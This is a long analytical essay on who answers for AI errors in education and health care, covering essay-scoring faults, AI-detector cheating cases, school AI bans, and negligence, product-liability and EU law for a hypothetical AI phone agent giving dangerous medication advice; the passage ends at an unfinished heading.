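In Massachusetts, a teacher found an AI scoring error and the state had to answer for it. Software scores the essays in the annual state tests, known as MCAS, after learning from examples scored by people. In 2025 the software misscored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

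In mid-July a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores did not fit the essays, and told the principal and the district's leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the assistant superintendent, found two essays whose scores were off by one and two points. A third had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. In the lowest grades tested, an essay can earn up to four points for its ideas and three for its English, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, so the software had given the third essay no points for either.

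Once the state's education department heard about the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department says it resolved the matter in early August, before families usually get their full reports. It explained the error publicly in September, after a television station had reported it, and attributed it to a temporary technical issue. It also said that the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That doesn't fit the other figures, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten each. The department may have meant one or two per school.

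People also score 10 percent of the essays to check the software. A random tenth of all the essays would have included about 140 of the faulty ones. The fault may have arisen outside the sample. But even if the sample included them, 140 essays among 75,000 would barely change an average, so comparing averages would miss them. Pulling out every essay on which the human and the software differ by several points should find them quickly. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10 percent may not be enough for such important scores, but how the state uses the sample may matter as much as its size.

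The Lowell teacher had not scored the essays or approved the scores, so nobody could blame the teacher for them. The state also releases preliminary results every year and gives districts time to report problems, so the teacher had a way to get the error reviewed. But this safeguard depends on someone comparing essays with scores in mid-July, and that person would probably notice a zero for a competent writer but not a score one point too low. In *Preliminary Information on Automated Test Scoring*, Riley (2018) mentioned faster results and, in time, significant savings when he told the state's education board why he was considering the technology. It would have been fair to ask him, as state commissioner, how much of the checking teachers would have to do.

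### An education plan drafted with AI

American law requires much more of schools when a pupil has a disability. A child who needs special education is entitled to an individualized education program (IEP), a written plan by a team that includes the child's parents and teachers. The school district owes the child an appropriate education, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court held that the plan must be reasonably calculated to let the child make progress appropriate in the child's circumstances. Disability law thus sets the standard that Rattigan could not find for teaching in general. Parents who think a plan falls short can ask for a hearing before an independent officer.

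Software can now draft these plans. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for healthy use of technology by children, tested four AI assistants for teachers and found that three could produce an IEP. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said the documents could look misleadingly polished, but the tools were not sophisticated enough to write a truly comprehensive plan.

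Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use these tools to generate IEPs, behaviour plans, progress reports or "504 plans" (which set out adjustments for disabled pupils under another federal law). Such documents draw on many sources over a long time, and the assistant has only the limited information the teacher gives it.

Suppose a teacher with many plans to write gives an AI assistant a nine-year-old's reading scores and asks for a draft. The assistant proposes easier books and a target for reading speed. The draft reads well, and the team adopts it. Nobody gave the software the report in another teacher's file, which shows that the boy spent the previous year on easier books and fell further behind. Torney gives easier texts as an example of advice that an inexperienced teacher may rely on too much, because struggling readers also need practice with texts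 at their grade level.

By spring the boy has made no progress and his parents ask for a hearing. The district has to defend the plan and can't blame the software, because the team adopted the draft as its own. If the parents win, the hearing officer can order a better plan and extra lessons to make up for the lost year. The teacher may have to give evidence, but the order is against the district. Within the district, her superiors can ask why she left out the old report, and she can object that they gave her a tool that drafts IEPs but no time to read the file.

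Common Sense Media also asked two of the assistants, Google's Gemini and MagicSchool, for ways to handle a disruptive pupil, changing only the pupil's name. Over many tries, "Annie" tended to get advice about calming things down, "Lakeesha" got "immediate" responses, and "Kareem" got little specific guidance. Torney thought the suggestions for Black-sounding names looked pretty good until he compared the full set with the full set for white-sounding names. A teacher could not have been expected to see this fault, because a teacher with one disruptive pupil sees one suggestion, much as a nurse sees one sepsis alert at a time.

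Google switched off its shortcut for behaviour strategies while it looked into the findings, and MagicSchool said it could not reproduce them. A district could check its own tools by running the same test with invented pupils. If it buys an assistant for every school and never runs the test, it should answer for any pattern the test would have found, though each teacher still answers for how she treats each pupil.

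### When a detector accuses a pupil

Unlike a wrong mark, an accusation of cheating requires the pupil to prove that something did not happen. In the best-documented American school case, the pupil had probably cheated. He and a partner at Hingham High School in Massachusetts submitted a script for a history documentary, and the detection service Turnitin marked parts of it as AI-generated.

Their teacher also checked the document's revision history, which showed that large parts had been pasted in and that the boy had spent about 52 minutes on it, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. Two other tools gave similar evidence, and the script cited books that do not exist. She showed him the results, and he admitted to her head of department that he had copied text from Grammarly, a writing program that can generate text. He got zeros on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday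 detention, and could start the project again.

His parents sued, asking the court to clear his record and raise his grade from a C-plus to a B. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, magistrate judge Levenson (2024) refused to order this while the case went on. He found that the school had not acted hastily, and doubted that courts have any role in second-guessing teachers on grades or on discipline short of suspension. Strong evidence made this an easy case, but a pupil accused on weak evidence would face the same reluctance.

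A university student in New York did win. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University who has autism, wrote a history essay in 2024 with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it 100 percent AI-generated. His professor gave it a zero and reported him. The university found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. According to Newsday, the accusation was partly that the essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student, and Newby said his disabilities and tutoring had shaped his style. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0 percent.

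In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered the university to expunge it. She did not decide who wrote the essay or whether detectors work. Courts ask only whether a private university acted rationally and followed its own rules, and Adelphi had not. The university official who decided the case ignored the other detectors' results and then handled the appeal against his own decision. Newby also did not get the adviser he was entitled to under the university's code.

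The professor and the integrity office each seem to have thought that the other was deciding. The office's notice told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. After the verdict, the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the office to consider the file and make its own decision, and that the system apparently treated a student as responsible by default unless the student contested the claim again. The judge held that this email undermined the accusation. A detector's score can thus become a verdict without anyone clearly deciding the case.

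Other accusations never get a ruling. According to a family's lawsuit in Palo Alto, California, a checker put a pupil's essay on *The Crucible* at 76 percent AI, and his English teacher made him rewrite it and cut his score to 65 out of 100. The Almanac reports that the father sued the teacher and two school officials, and also alleged discrimination against his son as a multilingual Asian boy. The father said he had supplied drafts, notes and revision history. The family dropped the suit in September 2026 after the boy changed schools (Cartwright, *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated*), so no court decided whether he had used AI.

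Many disputes probably look more like one in Maryland described in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). A pupil messaged her teacher through the school's online platform to deny using AI in her writing about music and to ask for a different detector. The teacher did not reply and lowered her grade. When the pupil's mother arranged a meeting, the teacher reported never having seen the message. The mother thought a detector might be useful once a teacher knows what a pupil can do, and Du and colleagues likewise want teachers to judge the writing first.

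Schools could avoid most of these failures with little effort. The teacher would need evidence besides the score, such as the revision history, and would have to talk to the pupil before lowering a mark. One named person would make the decision and someone else would hear any appeal. Hingham's teachers did most of this, which is one reason the judge saw no need to intervene.

### What official guidance gives teachers

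Guidance in the US, England and Australia leaves the teacher answerable for what AI produces, and none of it sets aside time to check.

The US Department of Education has no power over most classroom decisions. In 2025 it told schools that AI paid for with federal money should support teachers without replacing them, and its August 2026 letter on classroom technology calls device limits a local matter, according to K-12 Dive. The rules that bind teachers therefore come mostly from states and districts. New York City's rules are unusually specific. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, Samuels tells staff that they "remain responsible for the quality, accuracy, and appropriateness of what they produce" and promises them guidance and support. The city reviews tools for data privacy and security before schools may use them, but it is still working on ways to assess bias and whether a tool teaches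 well. A teacher who uses an approved tool therefore can't assume that anyone has checked its answers.

In England, the education department's policy paper, revised in 2025, makes both the person who produces a document and their organisation responsible for its quality. That is fairer than New York's wording, because a head teacher can't say that only the teacher is responsible for an AI-written report. The department has published free training materials, but schools choose whether to use them. Heads decide which tools to adopt, and the paper gives teachers no right to decline one.

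In 2023, Australia's education ministers agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools. It, too, keeps teachers and school leaders accountable for decisions they make with AI's help. Unlike the American and English guidance, it says that people affected by a tool should be able to question its output and any decisions based on it. A parent could quote that to a principal, but the framework is a set of principles and carries no penalties.

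### The bans in New York City and Los Angeles

A school system can also keep AI away from pupils, so that there are fewer errors to answer for. On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' own use of generative AI from preschool to eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High school students must take two 45-minute lessons about AI, and may use it in career courses or in one of five approved pilots. Pupils whose disability plans include assistive technology keep it, as the law requires.

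The rules for staff matter more for accountability. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, but nobody may use it for grading, behaviour monitoring, placement, promotion, graduation or "other decisions about students". Taitt's *No AI until high school* adds counselling pupils in crisis and developing special education plans to the prohibited uses. Unlike guidance elsewhere, New York's limits prevent a principal who wants faster marking from pressing teachers to approve AI grades. Read literally, they would also stop a teacher from punishing a pupil because of a detector's score, though the city does not mention detectors.

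Days before term, it was still unclear which tools New York City's school AI ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Michael Mulgrew, who leads the teachers' union, had complained that teachers and principals lacked clear guidance.

Los Angeles went further in restricting pupils' use of AI but did less to restrict staff. The district bars all pupils, an estimated 378,000, from using generative AI on its devices, according to LAist. The previous year, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship. Teachers may still use AI on district devices, so a chatbot may help decide a pupil's mark even though the pupil can't ask one on those devices to explain it.

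It is also unclear who answers to parents for the ban itself. Senior administrators imposed it on their own authority, reasoning that it followed the spirit of the elected school board's vote in June to limit screen time. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that board members learned of the ban at a committee meeting. One had thought the old rules still applied. Another, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the pause but was uneasy that the board had not made the decision. The district has no policy yet on what pupils do with their own devices, though it can track AI use by anyone logged in to a school account.

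Both districts had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and within months their leaders were talking about embracing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. This time, New York has asked an advisory coalition for recommendations by April 2027, and a Los Angeles committee is due to report by the end of the school year.

The makers of school software may force an earlier decision. In November 2026 Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). The Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement. If it keeps its ban, its pupils may need another way to search the web.

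## Who pays under negligence and product liability law

American courts regularly compensate patients for careless treatment but rarely compensate pupils for bad teaching. When an AI tool contributes to an injury in a hospital, the dispute is therefore over whether the nurse, the hospital or the tool's maker pays. Few such cases have reached a judgment. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025) reports that a group led by Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh is concerned that nobody may be clearly accountable.

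### Wrong advice about a blood thinner

A hospital sends home a 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and cause a stroke. She takes a blood thinner twice a day to prevent that. On Saturday the hospital's AI phone agent calls to check on her. She mentions some bruises and asks whether to keep taking the tablets, and the agent tells her to stop until her clinic appointment in two weeks. On Monday a nurse working through a queue of 60 calls signs the summary of this one, which reads "mild bruising, advice given", without opening the transcript. On Wednesday the woman has a stroke. Her care and other losses come to $2 million.

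To win damages for negligence, she must prove that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, that she was injured, and that the breach in fact caused the injury. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello sets out these four elements in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides on the website of the nurses' insurer NSO. The nurse and the hospital clearly owe their patient a duty of care, and a stroke is clearly an injury, so the dispute would be about breach and causation. Mello also notes that few negligent injuries become claims, so the woman would most likely pay for the error herself.

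### Whether the nurse was negligent

The nurse breached her duty if a competent nurse in the same circumstances would have caught the dangerous advice. A nurse who read the transcript would have, because suddenly stopping a blood thinner is a well-known cause of stroke. If hospital policy required her to read every transcript, the patient's lawyer will use that against her. If the hospital gave her two hours for 60 calls, her lawyer will point out that she had only two minutes for each and that her colleagues also rely on the summaries.

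The argument that colleagues do the same is weaker than it used to be. Courts traditionally judged professionals by what others in their field customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, restated the standard as the care that the profession regards as competent, and customary practice may fall short of that. Under this standard, it is no defence that everybody on the ward signs from the summary. Nurses who ignore AI could eventually fail the standard too, since *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) raises the possibility that reasonable practice will come to include using it.

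Mello points out that opaque models make it hard to prove that a clinician was unreasonable to accept or reject their output. This protects a nurse who trusted a risk score, but it does little for one who signed a plain-English transcript that she could have checked.

Causation is harder for the patient to prove. Blood thinners prevent roughly two-thirds of strokes in people with her condition, so about two of every three such patients who have a stroke after stopping the tablets would have avoided it by continuing. She must show that the advice more likely than not caused the stroke, and a two-thirds probability is enough.

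The same calculation gives a different result for the claim about the nurse's signature. The woman stopped her tablets on Saturday, and the nurse could not have phoned her before Monday. If the clot was as likely to have formed over the weekend as afterwards, a call on Monday would have had about a one in three chance of preventing the stroke. The nurse could then win even though she was careless, while a claim about the original phone call could still succeed. Some states would instead compensate the patient for the chance she lost, here a third of $2 million, or about $670,000.

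### How the hospital becomes liable

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. Signing off calls is part of the nurse's job, so the hospital or its insurer would normally pay for her negligence. In theory an employer can claim the money back from the employee, as the House of Lords allowed in 1957 in a case about a careless lorry driver, but employers almost never do. The claim may still harm the nurse's career. In the US, an insurer that pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named nurse must report the payment to a federal database that licensing boards and future employers can consult.

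Vicarious liability requires an employee who did something wrong, and software is not an employee. But the hospital still could not disclaim responsibility for the agent if other courts follow a small Canadian case. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling binds no other court and concerned a fare rather than an injury, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a hospital whose agent phones patients as to an airline with a chatbot on its website.

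The patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence, without blaming any member of staff. The leading American case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a college football player lost part of his leg after a doctor put his cast on too tightly. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could find the hospital negligent for having too few trained nurses at the bedside to recognise the gangrene. Pennsylvania's highest court went further in 1991 and required hospitals to keep their equipment safe and adequate, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care, though not every state accepts so broad a duty.

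In the blood thinner case, the hospital's own decisions look worse than the nurse's. It let the agent answer questions about medicines, which Mount Sinai does not allow its phone agent to do. It could have tested the agent beforehand by asking it about bruising, and it could have trained nurses to open the transcript whenever a patient mentions a drug. It also set a workload that made them unlikely to do so. Above all, it had the agent make calls on Saturday that nobody would review until Monday. A claim based on those calls does not depend on the nurse, and it avoids the weekend problem that weakens the case against her.

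The hospital's natural defence is that it had a nurse check every call. But if it argues that she should have caught the error, it exposes itself to vicarious liability for her negligence, and if it argues that nobody could have caught it, it concedes that the check was no safeguard. It could still win by showing that it had tested the agent properly and that the error was rare and unforeseeable.

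Mello's own example is harder. A hospital uses a tool called VitalSign, which scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk of sepsis reaches 25 percent. It replaces a check that nurses made at the start of each shift, using a less accurate calculator and their own observation. Mr Park, who has just had surgery, has unusual vital signs for reasons other than sepsis. VitalSign does not alert his nurse, Ms Dee, and by the time she notices that he is getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies.

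VitalSign finds more sepsis than the old screening, so the hospital can argue that buying it was reasonable. Mello seems right to ask whether the hospital should have told nurses to use it only as a supplement to the old screening, and what the hospital told them about its performance. The old screening might have caught Mr Park's sepsis, so if the hospital dropped it, the hospital would have to justify that. If the hospital kept it and Ms Dee skipped it because VitalSign showed no alert, the case against her is much stronger.

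### Why makers are hard to sue in the US

A patient who can sue the company behind the phone agent may prefer to, because product liability does not always require proof of carelessness. In principle, she needs to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. But several features of American law make such claims harder when the product is software.

Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods, so an AI agent may not count as a "product". In 2020 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected a product liability claim by a mother who alleged that her son was killed by a man whom a judge had released with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The court reasoned that the score was information and guidance, not a product under New Jersey law. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company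 Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. She limited the claim to the app's design and excluded the ideas expressed in the conversations. The company settled before trial.

The woman's lawyer would therefore argue that the agent's design caused her injury, because an agent that phones patients about their recovery will get questions about tablets, and its maker should have had it pass those questions to a nurse. Mello notes that plaintiffs also have difficulty showing that a reasonable safer design existed, but this case is easier than most because a hospital in New York already uses the safer design. The maker might reply that it offered that setting and the hospital turned it off.

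Next, the maker may argue that it owed the patient nothing because a human made the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama where this argument worked. The case was about a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, and the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The patient's family had no part in that licence, but the licence still helped to settle who had control. The argument applies poorly to the phone agent, because the agent's advice reached the woman two days before any human saw it.

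A related rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, lets the maker of a prescription drug or medical device warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor is expected to weigh the risks for that person. If the doctrine applies to software, a maker could defend itself by showing that it had warned the hospital about wrong answers on medicines. Courts have made exceptions where nobody weighs the risks for the patient. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker of an oral polio vaccine that a nurse had given to a baby in a Texas clinic. No doctor had considered the risk for that child, and the company had not made sure that the parents were warned. Like that nurse, a nurse who signs a transcript after the patient has acted on the advice is not an intermediary.

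Federal law can also block the claim through what lawyers call pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor inflated a balloon catheter beyond its labelled limit and it burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The US Supreme Court held that he and his wife could not sue under state law over the catheter's design or labelling, because a federal statute stops states from adding different requirements to those set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking FDA rules.

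*Riegel* has limited relevance to AI. In 1996 the Supreme Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that the FDA cleared through a lighter route, which mainly requires a device to be about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Most AI devices reach the market by that route or another short of premarket approval. Much hospital AI also falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. The phone agent might well fall outside it too if its maker sells it for appointment reminders. The maker would then have no pre-emption defence, and the patient would have no federal safety standard to rely on.

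Finally, she has to prove that a defect produced the wrong answer. The agent might give the right answer if asked the same question again, and neither she nor the hospital can see why it made the mistake. In cases like Mr Park's, the maker can also argue that nurses with the tool do better than nurses without it, so he might have died even if the nurse hadn't used it.

Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, is more optimistic about suing makers. He told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Florida ruling supports his view, but the Alabama ruling does not. Mello has found little evidence of software-related claims so far, so there are few cases to support either view.

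### What the contract does to the bill

A court decides what each defendant owes the patient, but the contract between the hospital and the maker can change who ultimately pays. The contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Suppose the jury awards the patient $2 million and blames the hospital and the maker equally. If the maker had agreed to indemnify the hospital for such losses, the maker would bear the full $2 million.

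| Contract | Hospital ends up paying | Maker ends up paying |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the maker | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Maker indemnifies the hospital, up to a year's fees of $150,000 | $850,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Maker indemnifies the hospital without limit | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The woman gets the same amount in every row if both companies can pay. Courts in some states read such clauses narrowly when a party seeks cover for its own negligence, so the result in the second row is not certain.

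A young AI company may be unable to pay its half of the damages. In some states the injured patient could then collect the whole sum from the hospital, and in others she would lose the company's half. Mello therefore advises hospitals to insist that developers carry adequate insurance. She thinks hospitals are in a buyer's market and can also bargain for an indemnity, the information they need to monitor the tool, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use do not apply. A large hospital chain can probably get all of this, but a small rural hospital may have to take the standard contract.

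KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a former independent medical examiner in Texas, argues that a disclaimer can leave a clinician worse off because she has agreed in writing that the judgment was hers alone. That is true of a doctor who buys a tool for a private practice. A ward nurse usually has not agreed to the terms herself, because the hospital accepted them, and her lawyer should point this out.

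Who pays depends largely on the evidence. Mello recommends keeping records of the tool's inputs, outputs and version, and of the reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendations. The Romanian hospital already asks its nurses to record the version. These records can hurt a hospital's case as easily as help it, but without them the hospital would struggle to show that the maker was at fault.

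### If a robot knocks the patient over

Now suppose the woman never went home. She is walking to the toilet with her drip stand when a delivery robot comes round the corner, catches the stand and knocks her down, breaking her hip.

| What she must prove | Wrong advice by phone | Collision with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is a product | Disputed | Plain |
| It was defective | Needs experts, and a safer design | People expect a hospital robot not to hit patients, though the maker may blame the hospital's set-up |
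| The defect caused the injury | Depends on statistics about strokes | The fall broke the hip |
| Nobody stood in between | The maker points to the nurse who signed | No one approved the collision |
| What happened | A transcript, if someone kept it | Witnesses, perhaps a camera, and the robot's log |

Pre-emption is unlikely to block her claim, because a cart that carries linen is not normally a medical device, though a robot that lifts patients might be.

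Her claim against the hospital is simpler too. In a malpractice suit she usually needs an expert to explain what competent nurses do, but she doesn't need one to prove ordinary negligence. The Michigan Supreme Court separated the two in *Bryant v. Oakpointe Villa Nursing Centre* (2004), about a woman who died trapped between her mattress and her bed rails. Claims that the home had trained its staff badly or failed to inspect the beds counted as malpractice, because they involved medical judgment. But the claim that the home failed to act after staff found her tangled in the rails the day before was ordinary negligence, because any juror could judge it. By the same reasoning, a hospital would have a poor defence if it knew its robot had clipped two drip stands last month and left it running.

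Courts have also had less trouble with software inside a physical device. In 2009 a Washington appeals court upheld punitive damages against Edwards Lifesciences, whose heart monitor had burned a patient's heart during surgery because of a software fault the company had known about. The court did not have to decide whether software by itself is a product, because the monitor clearly was one.

A plaintiff cannot win just by showing that a machine visibly failed. During Roland Mracek's prostate operation at a Pennsylvania hospital, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages and would not work, so the surgeons finished with other instruments. He later suffered impotence and pain and sued the maker, Intuitive Surgical. The federal courts ruled against him in 2009 and 2010 because he had no expert to show that the robot was defective or that its failure had caused his injuries. The woman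 in the corridor could easily show that the robot caused her injuries. She might still need an expert to show that it was defective if the maker says that the hospital had moved a wall and never updated the map.

In 2017 Washington's Supreme Court held that Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The case concerned Fred Taylor, who suffered serious complications in 2008 when a surgeon operated on him with the robot for the first time without an experienced supervisor. The company had argued that warning the surgeon was enough. On the court's view, a delivery robot's maker that knows about trouble at blind corners would have to tell the hospital, and the hospital could not then claim that it didn't know.

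If the robot had knocked down a nurse, she probably could not have sued the hospital, since workers' compensation pays injured employees a limited amount and usually bars them from suing their employer. She could have sued the robot's maker. In 1979 a parts-retrieving robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant, and in 1983 a Michigan jury awarded his family $10 million in a suit against the robot's manufacturer.

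### New rules in the EU

A patient in the EU will soon find it easier to sue the maker of a defective product. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI that runs on a remote server. Older products stay under the old rules, which left the status of software unclear. Two hospitals using the same phone agent could therefore be subject to different laws for years. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new directive.

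A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use and the effect of the product's ability, if any, to learn after release. Someone who has just left hospital will foreseeably ask about tablets, so the blood thinner patient has a good argument that the product was defective. As long as the maker controls the software, it also stays liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

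One obstacle in US law also exists in the EU, in a different form. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive also excludes pure information. The maker of the phone agent could argue that its agent only gave wrong information. It seems more natural to say that the software malfunctioned, since its whole purpose is to produce safe answers, but no court has yet ruled on this.

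The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs of what the agent told other patients who bruised. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

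For nurses, the most important rule is that a maker's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. If the nurse in Milan signs a wrong transcript, the maker still owes the patient full compensation for the harm the defect caused, though national law may let it recover part of that from the hospital. A contract cannot take away the patient's claim. A licence that leaves every decision to the clinician protected the Alabama developer, but it would protect the developer much less here.

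EU law does not ease claims against hospitals in the same way. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove where AI was involved, including against organisations that use it. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. A patient who blames a hospital's choice of tool or its staffing must therefore rely on national law, which varies by country. Suing the hospital is usually easier than suing the maker in the US, but the reverse may soon be true in the EU.

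The AI Act does not provide compensation, but it affects the same disputes. Hospitals' duties to oversee AI in medical devices start only in August 2028, as Tănase and colleagues note. Makers will also have to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Once these duties apply, an injured patient could rely on a presumption that a product was defective if its maker ignored them. Until then, the stricter liability law will be in force without the safety rules that would give it most of its effect.

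The Act covers schools when they use AI to decide admissions, assess what pupils have learned, place them at a level, or watch for cheating during tests. Schools' oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but the reform that delayed hospitals' duties also postponed theirs to 2 December 2027. A detector that checks homework may not be covered, since the wording concerns tests. Product liability will rarely help a pupil given a wrong mark, because the new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not a lost university place.

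### Proposals for dividing the cost

In the US, the dispute over who should pay has so far involved doctors, hospitals and technology companies. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says hospitals and the leading AI laboratories are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He says that in most states, health care providers are liable if something goes wrong while they use an AI tool. Hospitals are especially worried that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' data.

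In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, published a framework that gives distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The framework also targets the indemnity clauses in makers' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In the example of the $2 million award, ending these clauses would rule out the row in which the hospital pays for everything.

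*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for private practices, reprints the AMA's more exact standing policy. Under this policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. A person or organisation that orders others to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk should bear all the liability. Developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Anyone who imposes a gag clause about flaws or injuries becomes liable for the harm. Doctors who had no reason to know of safety concerns about a tool should not be liable for its performance.

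In November the AMA asked for federal and state laws to put much of this into effect. The laws would protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, and would require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limits. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a particular tool would be liable for the tool's harmful errors. The AMA is partly reacting to the doctors' own regulators. Law360 quotes the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld complaining that the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the doctor solely liable for harm from these tools, while the AMA wants liability to be shared.

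Linking liability to control makes sense, and the rule about compulsory tools fits nurses better than doctors because nurses have less choice. The shield is more doubtful because it would remove one defendant without making any other easier to sue. An American patient would still have to show that software is a product and prove a defect she cannot see. Compulsory insurance guarantees that a maker can pay if it loses, but it does not help a patient prove her case. Lawyers would also look harder at the remaining defendants, including the nurse. A law that combined the shield with something like the EU's disclosure duty and presumptions would treat patients more fairly.

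The other parties mostly want to pass the burden to someone else. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, and argue that opaque models make flaws hard for others to find. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is asking the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. If both got their way, a fault like the one in the phone agent could continue for months before anyone had a duty to look for it.

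Insurance may settle some questions about who pays sooner than legislation. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions by AI under a pilot scheme in Utah, has obtained malpractice cover, and Anderson told Tanner that Utah is considering shared liability. Anderson takes the policy as a sign that more technology companies will accept a share, particularly for systems that act partly on their own. An insurer has to estimate how often the software is wrong to set a premium, and it can raise the premium when claims come in. This gives the maker a reason to care about errors, which a disclaimer does not. How much a patient would gain depends on the policy's limits and exclusions.

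Nurses hardly appear in any of these proposals. The AMA's protection for people who had no reason to know of a fault covers only physicians. Its policy requires a "qualified human" at set points in clinical decisions that AI influences, and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A nurse who signs off phone calls does not qualify. If lawmakers adopted that definition, a hospital like the one in the blood thinner case would have no qualified reviewer. That would strengthen the claim against the hospital but would not protect the nurse. The AMA's framework does not fill the "accountability vacuum" that the ANA think tank complained of, because it divides liability among the other parties without addressing the nurse's.

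If the AMA's clause were widened slightly to cover licensed clinicians, the nurse would not be liable for the agent's tendency to give bad advice about medicines, which nobody had told her about. She would still have to explain why she signed for a transcript she had not opened.

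## Who is blamed after an error, and how it is investigated

Courts decide who pays for a nurse's mistake, but employers, licensing boards and patients' families each decide whom to blame, and they often disagree. The best-documented recent example in nursing involved a computerised drug cabinet, not AI.

### The wrong drug from a dispensing cabinet

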